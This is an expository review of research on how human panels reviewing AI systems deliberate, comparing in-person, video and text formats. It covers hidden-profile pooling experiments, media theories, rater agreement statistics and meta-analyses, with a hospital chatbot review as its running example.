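# How well human panels deliberate when they review AI systems, in person and at a distance

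## What review panels for AI systems do and how their deliberation is measured

A review panel is a group of people who jointly judge an AI system's outputs, its conduct or its fitness for release. Hospitals, AI companies and research teams all run such panels, under many names. At North Country Hospital in rural Vermont, a committee of clinicians, IT staff, compliance officers and ethicists examines each AI tool a department wants to use and recommends approval, conditional approval or deferral, according to Batchelder and Dale's *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, a sponsored article co-written by the committee's co-chair. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards for powerful new models. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, senior management accepts or rejects the advice and a board committee oversees the decision. A panel can have as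 few as two members. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people separately labelled 120 episodes of AI agents at work, then met to settle the 62 on which they had differed.

Some panels meet in person, and others by video, telephone or text. A group's medium is the channel it deliberates through. A group that communicates through technology is a mediated group, even if all its members work in the same building.

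Panels mostly work before a system goes live or after it has produced its outputs, which leaves them time to confer. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, distinguishes review before deployment from real-time oversight, in which an operator can step in before an output takes effect. It warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that, in both cases, adding people to a process does not by itself improve the outcome. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm, so it could not have protected students however well it deliberated.

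### One review, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to release a chatbot that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. The panel reviewing it consists of a pharmacist, a psychiatrist, a nurse, a software engineer and a patient representative.

Panel members begin by pooling evidence. Suppose a panel is reviewing a chatbot that gives medical advice. Everyone has read the vendor's test report, so its contents are shared information, while facts that only one member knows are unique information. The engineer knows that the chatbot loses track of the opening messages in a long conversation. The pharmacist knows that patients tend to mention kidney disease early on, and that ibuprofen can harm people who have it. Neither fact alone would stop a release, but together they mean that the chatbot may recommend ibuprofen to someone who mentioned kidney disease twenty messages earlier.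 Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a decision in which the best option becomes clear only when members combine what they separately know.

The panel also needs a list of what could go wrong, which can take a lot of work to produce. For *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote down what a chatbot should and should not do in 72 scenarios involving teenagers, and the team turned their notes into 22 safety criteria over 11 rounds of review, discussion and trial scoring. The team then ran thousands of simulated conversations and found some failures that no single question would have exposed. For chatbots given no extra safety instructions, the failure rate on the criterion about mental health diagnoses rose by 11.8 percentage points when the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal. A panel that lists only bad answers to direct questions would not test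 for this. A panel that draws up its list aloud may also lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time, a problem known as production blocking.

Some transcripts require reviewers to judge harm and distress, such as whether sympathy and a helpline number are an adequate reply to a patient who hints at suicide. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies with a common rubric. They disagreed most on suicide and self-harm, where professional norms might be expected to be firmest. Interviews suggested that the disagreement came from different but coherent approaches rather than carelessness: one put safety first, another gave priority to keeping the person engaged, and a third relied on cultural context.

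Finally, the panel has to decide whether to release the system, release it with conditions, or hold it. Members have less need to persuade one another if they know that someone else will break a deadlock. In *SafeTutors* (2026), which tests AI tutoring systems, pairs of annotators in the first two stages of labelling discuss their disagreements live, and a senior researcher settles any they cannot resolve. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* presents a checklist for British hospitals as an aid to discussion across professions. Under the checklist, unresolved disagreements go to a clinical safety or digital governance group.

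### Which tasks have an answer that someone can prove

A problem has a demonstrable answer if a member who finds the correct solution can show the others that it is correct. A judgement task depends on values, taste or weighing considerations, and has no answer that anyone can prove correct. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis defined demonstrability precisely in 1986, with four conditions. The members must accept a common system of rules, such as arithmetic, and have enough information between them. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer when they see it, and a member who has found it must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. One correct member can be enough to bring the group to the right answer when all four conditions hold. Otherwise, the group tends to adopt the view that most members held at the start.

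A question can have a correct answer that group members cannot prove to one another. This was true of the task in *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which asked people to identify the paragraph written by a language model in each of 14 three-paragraph news articles. In the groups that worked without the researchers' discussion chatbot, participants scored 46% alone and 55% after discussing the articles by text chat, where guessing would give 33%. Some of the improvement may come from seeing the same articles a second time. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025), an experiment with medical questions, controlled for this by having one group answer the questions again without discussion.

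Pooling evidence comes closest to a demonstrable problem among the four tasks in the chatbot review. Once the engineer and the pharmacist have both shared what they know, anyone can run the conversation and see whether the chatbot recommends ibuprofen. Listing failures is only partly demonstrable. The panel can test each suspected failure, but nobody can prove that the list is complete, and choosing which suspected failures to test takes judgement.

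Assessing harm and distress is an emotional judgement task, because the members' own feelings, or their reading of the patient's feelings, affect the verdict. The final decision on release is also a judgement task, since it weighs possible harm against the good the service might do. A panel can make that decision more demonstrable by fixing a rule beforehand, for instance that any dangerous dose in testing blocks release, but people can still disagree about whether a rule has been met. The two annotators in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* had the same written policy and still found it comparatively hard to agree on whether an AI agent had complied with it. They met to settle what "compliant" meant, then judged the episodes again.

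### Five measures of quality

**Accuracy** is the share of cases with a known answer that a group gets right. For a safety panel, it helps to count misses (dangerous replies that the panel passed) separately from false alarms, because their consequences are very different. Accuracy is the most direct measure, but it requires an answer key, which most judgement tasks don't have.

**The share of relevant facts discussed** suits the pooling task. Experimenters give each member a known set of facts, record the discussion, and count how many the members mention, usually counting shared and unique facts separately. If the chatbot panel's members held 20 relevant facts and mentioned 12, the share would be 60%. Outside the laboratory nobody has the full list, so a working panel cannot calculate its own share.

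**Inter-rater reliability** expresses how closely different reviewers agree when they score the same cases. Raw agreement can mislead. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 replies as harmful. If both flagged at random they would still agree on about 82 replies, nearly all of them ones that both had passed. Cohen's kappa, a common coefficient, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

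If the two reviewers agree on 88 replies, κ is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. The reviewers have only four flagged replies in common, despite their high agreement rate of 88%.

Researchers often measure agreement on scaled scores with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases. The psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues recruited reached between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the factor they were scoring, which is below the usual minimum of 0.40. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians who rated concerning chatbot behaviour reached 0.31. But the clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reached about 0.77 when they rated how chatbots handled suicide risk. They chose among labels such as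 "best practice" and "high potential for harm", while the psychiatrists scored eight factors on five-point scales. The coarser labels and the choice of statistic may each explain part of the gap, since different kinds of coefficient are not strictly comparable. Either way, low agreement does not seem inevitable in this subject.

**Equality of participation** is how evenly members share the talking, usually measured in words or turns. It measures the quality of deliberation only indirectly. A pharmacist who never speaks cannot contribute the fact about ibuprofen, but five people who speak equally often may all be repeating the vendor's report. Some researchers therefore score what members say. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), for example, applies the Discourse Quality Index, which covers several aspects of discussion, including whether speakers give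 reasons and treat other views with respect.

**Confidence matched to accuracy**, or calibration, means that people are right about as often as they think they are. A well-calibrated panel that is 80% sure of each verdict should be right on about 80% of them. A weaker test is whether confident judgements are correct more often than hesitant ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants read a debate between two AI debaters about a point of science or technology and chose the side they believed. Overall, 61% of their judgements were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100. Confidence therefore partly predicted accuracy, but the scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so its scores do not translate directly into probabilities.

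A group can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Imagine that three doctors review 20 chatbot replies, six of which contain a dangerous dose. All three tend to trust a cautious tone. They flag the same four replies, which are blunt but harmless, and pass the other 16, including all six dangerous ones. They agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but have classified only half the replies correctly. Mistakes that reviewers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and a third doctor with the same habit adds no protection against them.

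Real groups show milder versions of this. In a study by Lee and colleagues, half of the groups had a chatbot that prompted members to explain their reasoning and draw one another in. Participation became more even, but accuracy was only 2.7 points higher than in the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, some participants then discussed the debate by text chat in groups of two to four. Among the 50 who had started with a false belief about the general topic, accuracy was 48% both before and after the discussion, while average confidence rose from 62.8 to 68.2. If asked, these participants might well have said that the discussion had helped.

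### What two theories predict about the medium

The organisation researchers Richard Daft and Robert Lengel developed media richness theory in the 1980s. A medium is rich if it allows quick feedback, carries many cues such as tone and facial expression, permits natural language and feels personal. Conversation in person is the richest medium, followed by video (which came later), the telephone and then written text, which is lean. Daft and Lengel distinguished two problems that a group may have. Under uncertainty, the group lacks information, which a lean medium can supply efficiently. Under equivocality, members interpret the information they have in conflicting ways, and they need a rich medium to work out a common meaning.

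Media synchronicity theory, which Alan Dennis, Robert Fuller and Joseph Valacich set out most fully in 2008, grew out of dissatisfaction with this ranking. They argued that almost every group task mixes two processes, conveyance and convergence, which call for different levels of synchronicity. Synchronicity means that people work together at the same time with a common focus. A low level suits conveyance, in which members pass on new information and each needs time to digest it. A high level suits convergence, in which members check that they understand the information in the same way and settle on a common view. Synchronicity rises with fast delivery and natural cues such as speech, and falls when a medium lets many people contribute at once, polish a message before sending it, or reread it. Groups whose members already know one another and the work need less synchronicity.

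Applied to the chatbot review, the two theories give these predictions:

| Task | Type of task | Media richness theory | Media synchronicity theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling evidence | Mostly demonstrable | Text is enough while the meaning of the facts is clear | Text or documents first, then live talk about what the facts add up to |
| Listing possible failures | Items testable, completeness a matter of judgement | Text is enough for plain items; speech helps with vague ones | Text, because everyone can contribute at once |
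| Judging harm and distress | Emotional judgement | In person, with video next best | Private reading first, then live talk |
| Reaching a verdict | Judgement | In person, with video next best | In person or by video, with the telephone a little behind |

Media richness theory and media synchronicity theory differ mainly on how a panel should work before it reaches a verdict. According to richness theory, a panel picks a medium to fit the task. Synchronicity theory implies that the panel should expect to change medium partway through, and that a meeting held entirely in person may leave members too little time to study the evidence.

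Tests have given the older theory little support. In 1998 Dennis and Susan Kinney had pairs make decisions through media of differing richness and found that matching the medium to the equivocality of the task did not improve the decisions. A recent experiment gives the theory partial support. Streuber, Rogula and colleagues (2026), in *Remote collaboration in virtual reality induces physiological synchrony comparable to face-to-face interaction*, asked 23 groups of three to think of unusual uses for objects. Groups that met in person produced ideas from a wider range of categories than groups on video. They also produced slightly more ideas, averaging 27.7 against 25.9, but that difference was not significant. Groups in virtual reality had the fewest ideas, averaging 24.4, even though virtual reality gave members a much stronger sense of a common space than video did. The statistical tests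 appear to treat the 69 participants as independent, although they worked in 23 groups, which would overstate the strength of the evidence.

### How much direct evidence exists

Researchers could test the effect of meeting format directly by having many panels review the same AI system, some in person and others by video, telephone or text, and comparing their verdicts. Searches of the main preprint server for computer science found no such experiment from 2025 or 2026, but they did not cover medical databases or the press, so one may exist elsewhere.

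The closest studies each use a single medium. Carro and colleagues and Lee and colleagues had people discuss AI-written material only by text chat, so their results cannot show whether the same people would have done better in person. Studies of clinicians rating chatbots mostly report scores that the clinicians gave separately. This gap may partly result from how researchers have framed the subject. In the opinion piece *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that work on human oversight has concentrated on the relationship between an AI system and the person in charge of it and neglected relationships among the people involved.

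Evidence about the medium therefore has to come from groups that did the same kinds of task for other reasons, such as juries and committees that award research grants. This evidence is relevant because a medium affects how people speak, listen and read, and much of that effect should be the same whether they are discussing a chatbot or a grant application. It applies best where the tasks match closely, and less well where the groups differ in ways that affect communication. Laboratory groups are often strangers who meet once, whereas members of a hospital committee may work together for years and, according to the synchronicity account, should lose less by meeting remotely. Unlike jurors, AI reviewers who disagree about what a chatbot does can often open it during the meeting and try it again.

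## Pooling scattered evidence in a room and over Zoom

Panels bring together people who know different things, in the hope that the group can use everything its members know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested this by asking groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four of each. In some groups every member read all of this. In the others each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, so A looked like a poor choice to everyone, even though the group together had all the information. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, report that 83% of the fully informed groups chose A, but only 18% of the groups with scattered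 information did. Many later experiments have found the same failure.

### A hidden profile in numbers

The panel reviewing the hospital chatbot includes a pharmacist, an engineer and a nurse. Suppose ten equally important facts bear on its decision.

| Who knows | Facts | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| All three | It passed the vendor's accuracy test; it replies within seconds; patients in a trial liked it; it gives a helpline number when a patient mentions self-harm | Release |
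| Pharmacist only | It gives an outdated maximum dose for one painkiller; it misses an interaction between two common drugs | Holding back |
| Engineer only | It loses track of the opening messages in a long conversation; the vendor can change the underlying model without notice | Holding back |
| Nurse only | Patients with little English misread its advice; the night telephone line to which it refers urgent cases often goes unanswered | Holding back |

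Each reviewer sees four reasons to release the chatbot and two to hold it back, so arrives at the meeting favouring release. Together they have six reasons to hold back and four to release. If they voted at the start of the meeting, they would unanimously choose release, against the balance of their combined evidence. In these experiments, the "best" option is only the one with the most facts behind it. Stasser and Titus did not claim that this option was correct, and in a real review one dangerous dose could outweigh everything else in the table.

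Discussion should solve the problem if reviewers mention enough of what they know, because each can learn four new reasons to hold back and no new reason to release. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A unique fact then comes up 40% of the time. A shared fact comes up about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), because any of three people might mention it. On average, the panel hears 3.1 reasons to release and 2.4 to hold back.

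Even reviewers who forget nothing would leave this meeting with an average of four reasons to release the system and 3.6 to hold it back. They brought two of the reasons to hold it back and learned the other 1.6, on average, from colleagues. In this example, reviewers have to mention more than half of what they know before they leave with more reasons, on average, to hold the system back than to release it.

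### Why discussion favours shared facts

The calculation assumes that people's preferences don't affect which facts they mention. Stasser and Titus argued that they do, because facts that support someone's preference come to mind more easily and people in a debate expect one another to argue for their own side. All three reviewers start out in favour of release. If that raises their chance of mentioning a favourable fact to 50% and lowers their chance of mentioning an unfavourable one to 30%, the panel hears an average of 3.5 reasons to release and 1.8 to hold back.

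Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that after a fact has been mentioned, groups also repeat it more often if it is shared than if it is unique, which adds to the imbalance. Shared facts are also easier to believe. Two colleagues can confirm that the chatbot passed the vendor's test, but nobody else can vouch for the nurse's account of the unanswered telephone line. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, cite an earlier experiment in which participants were more likely to switch from a worse option to a better one when shared facts were not repeated.

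The researchers' transcripts show how groups can fail to pool evidence. Groups of four students chose a president for a new university campus, and nobody had told them that their information sheets differed. In one group, a student eventually admitted to pretending that her sheet contained the facts others were reading out, and another said she had done the same. Fourteen of the 17 groups whose discussions the researchers examined began by asking each member which candidate they preferred. A group that starts this way can easily end up negotiating between preferences without comparing the evidence.

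Discussing every fact may not be enough either, because people keep judging new evidence in light of their first preference. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that, for this reason, almost half of all groups would still fail if they exchanged everything they knew. But pooling is still necessary. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that groups of three spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

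### The same task in person, over Zoom and in masks

These difficulties arise in person, so the question is whether video makes them worse. Javalagi, Harris-Watson and DeChurch (2023) could test this in *Zooming in and Zoning out* because they were already using a hidden profile to teach team decision-making when the pandemic began. Teams of four to seven students received data on three planets that orbit other stars. The data came in four different sets, and every team had at least one member with each set. They had 30 minutes to choose the planet best able to support a human colony.

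The exercise ran in seven courses at four institutions over four years. The task and the time limit stayed the same, while public health rules determined how the teams met:

| Format | When | Teams | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | Before January 2020 | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Zoom | March 2020 to June 2021 | 96 | 8 | 8% |
| In person with masks | September 2021 to January 2022 | 19 | 3 | 16% |

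If format made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the unmasked in-person teams and the Zoom teams would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such comparisons. The masked teams did not differ significantly from either other group.

A team that picked a planet at random would be right a third of the time. Teams that met in person did no better, so most of them did not solve the hidden profile. The Zoom teams did much worse than guessing, which is possible because each member's share of the data points towards the wrong planet.

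Javalagi and colleagues recommend that organisations schedule important decisions for days when everyone is in the office, but they acknowledge that their design cannot establish cause because they did not assign teams to formats at random. Unlike the earlier teams, the Zoom teams were living through the stress and disruption of a pandemic. And 89 of the 96 Zoom teams did the exercise in autumn 2020, so anything unusual about that term's courses or students would look like an effect of Zoom.

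The researchers tried to rule out the pandemic as an explanation by comparing remote teams from spring 2020, when the disruption was new, with those from the autumn. One of the seven spring teams was correct, as were seven of the 89 autumn teams, and the researchers took the lack of improvement as a sign that the phase of the pandemic did not matter. This is weak evidence. One more correct team in spring would have doubled that season's rate from 14% to 29%. More importantly, both groups worked during the pandemic, so comparing them cannot show how either would have done without it.

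The masked teams offer a better test, because they met in person during the pandemic. If the pandemic caused the drop, they should have done about as badly as the Zoom teams, with one or two correct out of 19. If Zoom caused it, about six should have been correct. Three were correct, which is compatible with both explanations.

The researchers also did not measure what people shared. The Zoom teams may have mentioned fewer unique facts, or mentioned them but failed to put them together. Javalagi and colleagues suggest two possible causes, fatigue from video calls and the temptation to do other things during them. The study cannot distinguish between these causes, and each would call for a different remedy.

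### A randomised comparison

Moser, Chiquet and colleagues (2020), in *Group Decision-Making in Multi-User Immersive Virtual Reality*, avoided the problem of timing by assigning groups to a format at random. Their 174 participants, with an average age of 18, formed 58 groups of three. Some groups met in person, some by video, and some in virtual reality, where headsets showed them one another's avatars around a virtual table. Each group had to choose the best of four job candidates. Members had 25 minutes to memorise an information sheet, which the experimenter then took away. The discussion that followed had no time limit.

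The three formats produced much the same discussion. Overall, groups mentioned an estimated 81% of the shared facts and 59% of the unshared ones, and this gap was similar in every format. The estimated chance of choosing the right candidate was 20% in person, 27% by video and 40% in virtual reality, compared with 25% for a random choice. These estimates are very uncertain because there were fewer than 20 groups per format on average. The 95% intervals run from 6% to 42% in person, 11% to 50% by video and 20% to 62% in virtual reality, so the apparent advantage of virtual reality may well be chance.

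The estimates show no clear difference between video and in-person discussion, but they don't rule one out. The odds of a fact coming up could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.1 times as high by video as in person. A fact that comes up 59% of the time in person could therefore come up anywhere from roughly 45% to 75% of the time by video. A drop to near 45% would matter to a safety panel.

In the exoplanet study, the odds of a correct decision were 18 to 42 in person and 8 to 88 over Zoom, so the Zoom odds were about a fifth of the in-person odds. Moser and colleagues' interval for the same ratio runs from about 0.3 to 7. Their results are therefore hard to reconcile with a penalty as severe as the one the exoplanet teams seemed to suffer, but easily compatible with a smaller one.

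Randomisation makes this the better test of video itself, but not necessarily the better guide to remote work. The participants had signed up with people they knew, had practised with the video software beforehand, and sat in laboratory rooms while the researchers recorded their screens. Students joining a class over Zoom in 2020 had a deadline and could read their email without anyone noticing. Both results could hold if video harms a group's performance only a little, and distraction and time pressure harm it more. Neither study can test this explanation. A remote AI review panel probably falls somewhere in between, with members who know one another but also have other work open on their screens.

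### What the meta-analyses add

Because these studies are small, it helps to combine their results in a meta-analysis. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod published one in 2012 that covered 65 hidden-profile studies. They distinguished information coverage, which is how much of its unique information a group mentions, from discussion focus, which is how much of the discussion concentrates on that information. If the chatbot reviewers mention all six of their unique facts once and spend the rest of an hour on the vendor's test, their coverage is complete but their focus is low.

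According to Nicholson and colleagues, a meta-analysis found that coverage had a correlation of 0.56 with decision quality and focus a correlation of 0.25. Coverage therefore accounts for about 31% of the variation in quality between groups, which is a lot for a single feature of a discussion. This suggests that a chair should care more about whether every fact has come up than about how the panel divides its time. These are correlations, however, and more capable groups may both share more and reason better. Moser and colleagues report from the same meta-analysis that mediated and in-person groups were, on average, equally good at pooling information and solving the task. The results varied greatly between studies, with some favouring each side.

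Some of that variation may come from grouping all technology together. *A meta-analytic investigation of virtuality and information sharing in teams* (Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and colleagues, 2011) used 94 studies to compare media. It classed email and shared databases as highly virtual, and video, telephone and instant messaging as less so. It also separated the sharing of unique facts from openness, which is how much information a team exchanges regardless of who already knew it. In the table below, a positive correlation means teams using the first medium shared more.

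| Comparison | Measure | Correlation | Studies | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and databases against in person | Unique facts | 0.43 | 6 | 240 |
| Video, telephone and chat against in person | Unique facts | −0.13 | 11 | 269 |
| Email and databases against in person | Openness | 0.19 | 10 | 332 |
| Video, telephone and chat against in person | Openness | 0.25 | 17 | 338 |
| Email and databases against video, telephone and chat | Openness | −0.42 | 3 | 79 |

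The clearest result is that teams using email and databases shared more of their unique facts than teams that met in person. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who write have time to think and look things up, and feel less pressure from higher-status colleagues. The result also fits media synchronicity theory, which predicts that text suits passing on new information. It is a reason for review panels to have members write down what they know before they meet.

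The evidence that email and databases reduce openness is much weaker. It comes only from a comparison with video, telephone and chat, based on three studies and 79 groups. Teams using email and databases were slightly more open than teams that met in person, but the difference could be due to chance. The finding that teams using both technology and in-person meetings share the most information is no stronger, since the comparison with teams that only met in person is based on two studies.

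These averages are also weak evidence about Zoom. The less virtual category mixes video with telephone and chat, and its true value for unique facts could easily be zero. The studies all date from 2011 or earlier, and 84% used students.

An earlier, more pessimistic meta-analysis by Boris Baltes and colleagues (2002) concluded that groups communicating by computer made worse decisions than groups in person. According to *The impact of virtuality on team effectiveness in organizational and non-organizational teams* (Purvanova and Kenda, 2022), it found that the computer groups were less accurate and less efficient, and their members were less satisfied. But Purvanova and Kenda point out that short-lived student teams made up 76% to 100% of the studies in earlier meta-analyses of this kind. They therefore analysed 73 samples of teams in real organisations separately from 109 samples of other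 teams, mostly student teams.

In the student-dominated samples, teams that relied more on technology or worked further apart did worse on all four broad types of outcome. The correlation with "productive" outcomes, such as earnings and accuracy, was −0.16. In organisations it was 0.07, and none of the four types showed a reliable effect in either direction. This is encouraging for working panels, but the contrast is weak for accuracy, the measure closest to a hidden profile. The correlation with accuracy was −0.13 across 35 samples of non-organisational teams and 0.05 across just three samples from organisations, and the difference was not statistically significant.

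How long a team works together may be part of the explanation. For productive outcomes, the correlation was −0.21 in teams that typically lasted about an hour and close to zero in those that typically lasted about a month. But the short-lived teams tended to be undergraduates in laboratories, so the analysis cannot isolate the effect of time. Organisations also choose which teams work remotely, and presumably pick those likely to do it well. With those reservations, outside experts who meet once to review a chatbot look more like the short-lived teams, so they may lose more by meeting remotely than a hospital committee that meets every month.

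### Disagreement, real and assigned

In 1985, Stasser and Titus tested whether disagreement helps groups whose members would otherwise all arrive with the same mistaken preference. They distributed the facts so that half of a group would lean towards one inferior candidate and half towards another. Of these groups, 12% chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of those in which everyone's facts favoured the same inferior one. Disagreement looked more helpful in a 2002 experiment by Felix Brodbeck and colleagues. Half of the groups in which all three members preferred different candidates chose the best one, compared with 5% of those with a single dissenter and none of those that agreed at the start. But there were only three candidates, so a group with three different preferences always included someone who already supported the best one.

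Schulz-Hardt and colleagues removed this ambiguity by adding a fourth candidate, so that all three members of a group could prefer different candidates and all be wrong. Among their 135 groups, those whose members all preferred the same inferior candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed did significantly better even when nobody began with the right answer, and better still when somebody did. One dissenter helped about as much as having all three members prefer different candidates. Disagreement helped mainly because groups discussed the candidates more intensively, and partly because they were less biased in choosing what to discuss.

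A panel cannot order its members to disagree sincerely, so organisations often appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict. They warned that the benefit might shrink when the facts are more misleading. In a related procedure, each member argues for one option. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that this brought more facts into the discussion but did not improve decisions.

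Most of this research used students, who might handle evidence less well than people who make decisions for a living. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, therefore gave a hidden profile to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, in groups of three. Eight other board members, who saw the complete profiles of the three candidates, had all picked the same one as best. When the information was divided among the members of a group, only eight of the 42 groups that reached a unanimous decision chose that candidate. In 35 groups, at least two members favoured the same candidate before the discussion, and 29 of these groups chose the candidate they favoured. The groups were still fairly confident that they had chosen well.

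Half of the groups used a discussion procedure, either assigned advocates or a sheet for listing each candidate's strengths and weaknesses. Three of these 21 groups chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 without a procedure. The difference means little with so few groups, but there is no sign that the procedures helped. They did make people feel that they had weighed the pros and cons more thoroughly, which is a danger for a safety panel, whose members may take a structured meeting as proof of a careful review. The result also weakens the case for real dissent. In seven groups, each of the three members had preferred a different candidate, so one of them must have favoured the best, yet none of the seven groups chose it.

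Assigned roles are therefore a poor substitute for real differences of opinion. An organisation is more likely to get these if it appoints people who already disagree about a system, and it can identify them by holding private votes before the discussion.

### Making clear who knows what

Another approach is to tell a group that its members hold different facts, and who knows what. Nobody was told this in the board members' experiment or in Nicholson and colleagues' study. Someone who hears an unfamiliar fact may then assume they overlooked it on their own sheet, and keep quiet. Nicholson and colleagues' review of remedies includes a 1995 experiment by Garold Stasser and others in which making clear who knew what improved both information sharing and the decision.

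This remedy is easier to apply to AI review than to most laboratory tasks. A pharmacist and a software engineer already expect to know different things, and the chair can ask each of them what they have found that nobody else could have. But job titles don't show everything a panelist knows. The nurse in the worked example knows about the unanswered telephone line from working nights, and the others might never think to ask about it. Letting panelists keep their notes should also help, because a review cited by Coffeng and colleagues found that access to the information during a discussion can increase sharing. Coffeng's and Moser's teams both took the information sheets away before the discussion, which a real panel would have no reason to do.

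The order of discussion also matters. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of the in-person groups that shared facts before preferences solved the hidden profile, compared with 7% of groups that began with preferences.

Nicholson and colleagues tested a version of the premortem, in which a group imagines that its decision has turned out badly and works out why. Their second study included 59 groups of students that had initially chosen the wrong candidate. Of the 33 groups that did the exercise, 10 switched to the right candidate, while none of the 26 that did an unrelated word task switched to the right one. The exercise did not make people significantly more aware that they held different facts, so it seems to have worked in some other way, perhaps by weakening their attachment to their first choice.

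That would also explain a less welcome result from their first study, in which all 56 groups did the exercise. Eleven of the 25 groups that had been wrong changed to the best candidate, but 18 of the 31 that had been right abandoned it, so the number of correct groups fell from 31 to 24. There was no comparison group, so some might have changed their minds without the exercise. The second study can't show whether the exercise made correct groups switch, because its analysis left out every group that was initially right.

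## Listing possible failures by voice, video and text

A review panel won't test for a failure nobody has thought of, yet often only a few people list the possible failures. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teams (groups that attack AI systems to find their weaknesses), found that test plans often came from the red team alone or from a few chosen specialists, such as psychologists. A hospital panel can also draw on a nurse and a patient representative. How many of their ideas reach the list depends partly on whether the panel meets in person and whether its members speak or write.

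### Pairs in person and on video

Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav published a large comparison of video and in-person idea generation in *Nature* in 2022. According to Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity*, they randomly paired 602 people in the laboratory and had each pair think of creative uses for a frisbee or bubble wrap, either in person or by video. Andrews (2022) reports in *Thinking Inside the Box*, Stanford's account of the work, that the in-person pairs produced 15% to 20% more ideas.

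The researchers then repeated the comparison at a telecommunications infrastructure company, with 1,490 engineers at sites in five countries. Random pairs invented products and chose one to submit to the company, which might develop it. In-person pairs again had about 15% more ideas than video pairs. Their ideas were also rated more original and differed more from one another.

Brucks and Levav excluded a group of engineers in Poland, who met in a hotel conference room and largely ignored the instructions. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that the hotel's coffee and cookies particularly distracted them. Excluding a site because of participants' behavior gives researchers some room to shape a result, but the laboratory experiment points in the same direction.

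The researchers think that people on a video call keep their eyes on the screen because looking away seems rude, and that this narrower field of view narrows their thinking. To test this, they put the same objects, including filing cabinets, a bowl of lemons and a poster of a skeleton, in every laboratory room. Eye tracking showed that video partners spent more time looking at each other and less around the room than pairs who met in person. Video partners also remembered fewer of the objects afterwards. People who looked around more, and remembered more, tended to have more ideas.

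The last of these findings is a correlation, and more alert people may both notice more and think of more ideas. A stronger test would keep people on a call and change only where they look. Brucks recommends turning the camera off while generating ideas, but her evidence is that her students said they felt freer. The researchers found that video pairs trusted each other as much as in-person pairs did, which makes it less likely that awkwardness caused the gap.

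When more than two people meet by video, they also can't tell who is looking at whom. In *Social gaze dynamics in teams*, an eye-tracking study of three-person teams, people returned a colleague's direct gaze about 26% of the time in person and 11% on video. They coordinated their attention to the task equally well in both settings.

### Larger groups on video

Most panels have more than two members, so experiments with larger groups are a closer match. *Exploring Group Creativity in Face-To-Face Versus Virtual Settings* (2025) reports the biggest gap between in-person and video groups. In the experiment, 54 groups of four business students either sat around a table or joined a Microsoft Teams call from separate places. They had ten minutes to think of uses for a coat hanger, a paper cup or a sheet of paper. In-person groups averaged 23.0 ideas and video groups 14.0, or 39% fewer. The groups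 then spent five minutes getting to know one another by describing films they had enjoyed, and looked for further uses of the same object. This time in-person groups averaged 19.4 ideas and video groups 7.9, so the icebreaker had not closed the gap. The ideas were about equally original in both settings, judged by how often other groups had thought of them.

Part of this gap may come from how the groups kept their lists. The in-person groups wrote on a shared sheet of paper, while the video groups had to discuss their ideas aloud and type them into the chat. People on the calls may have mentioned some ideas that nobody added to the list.

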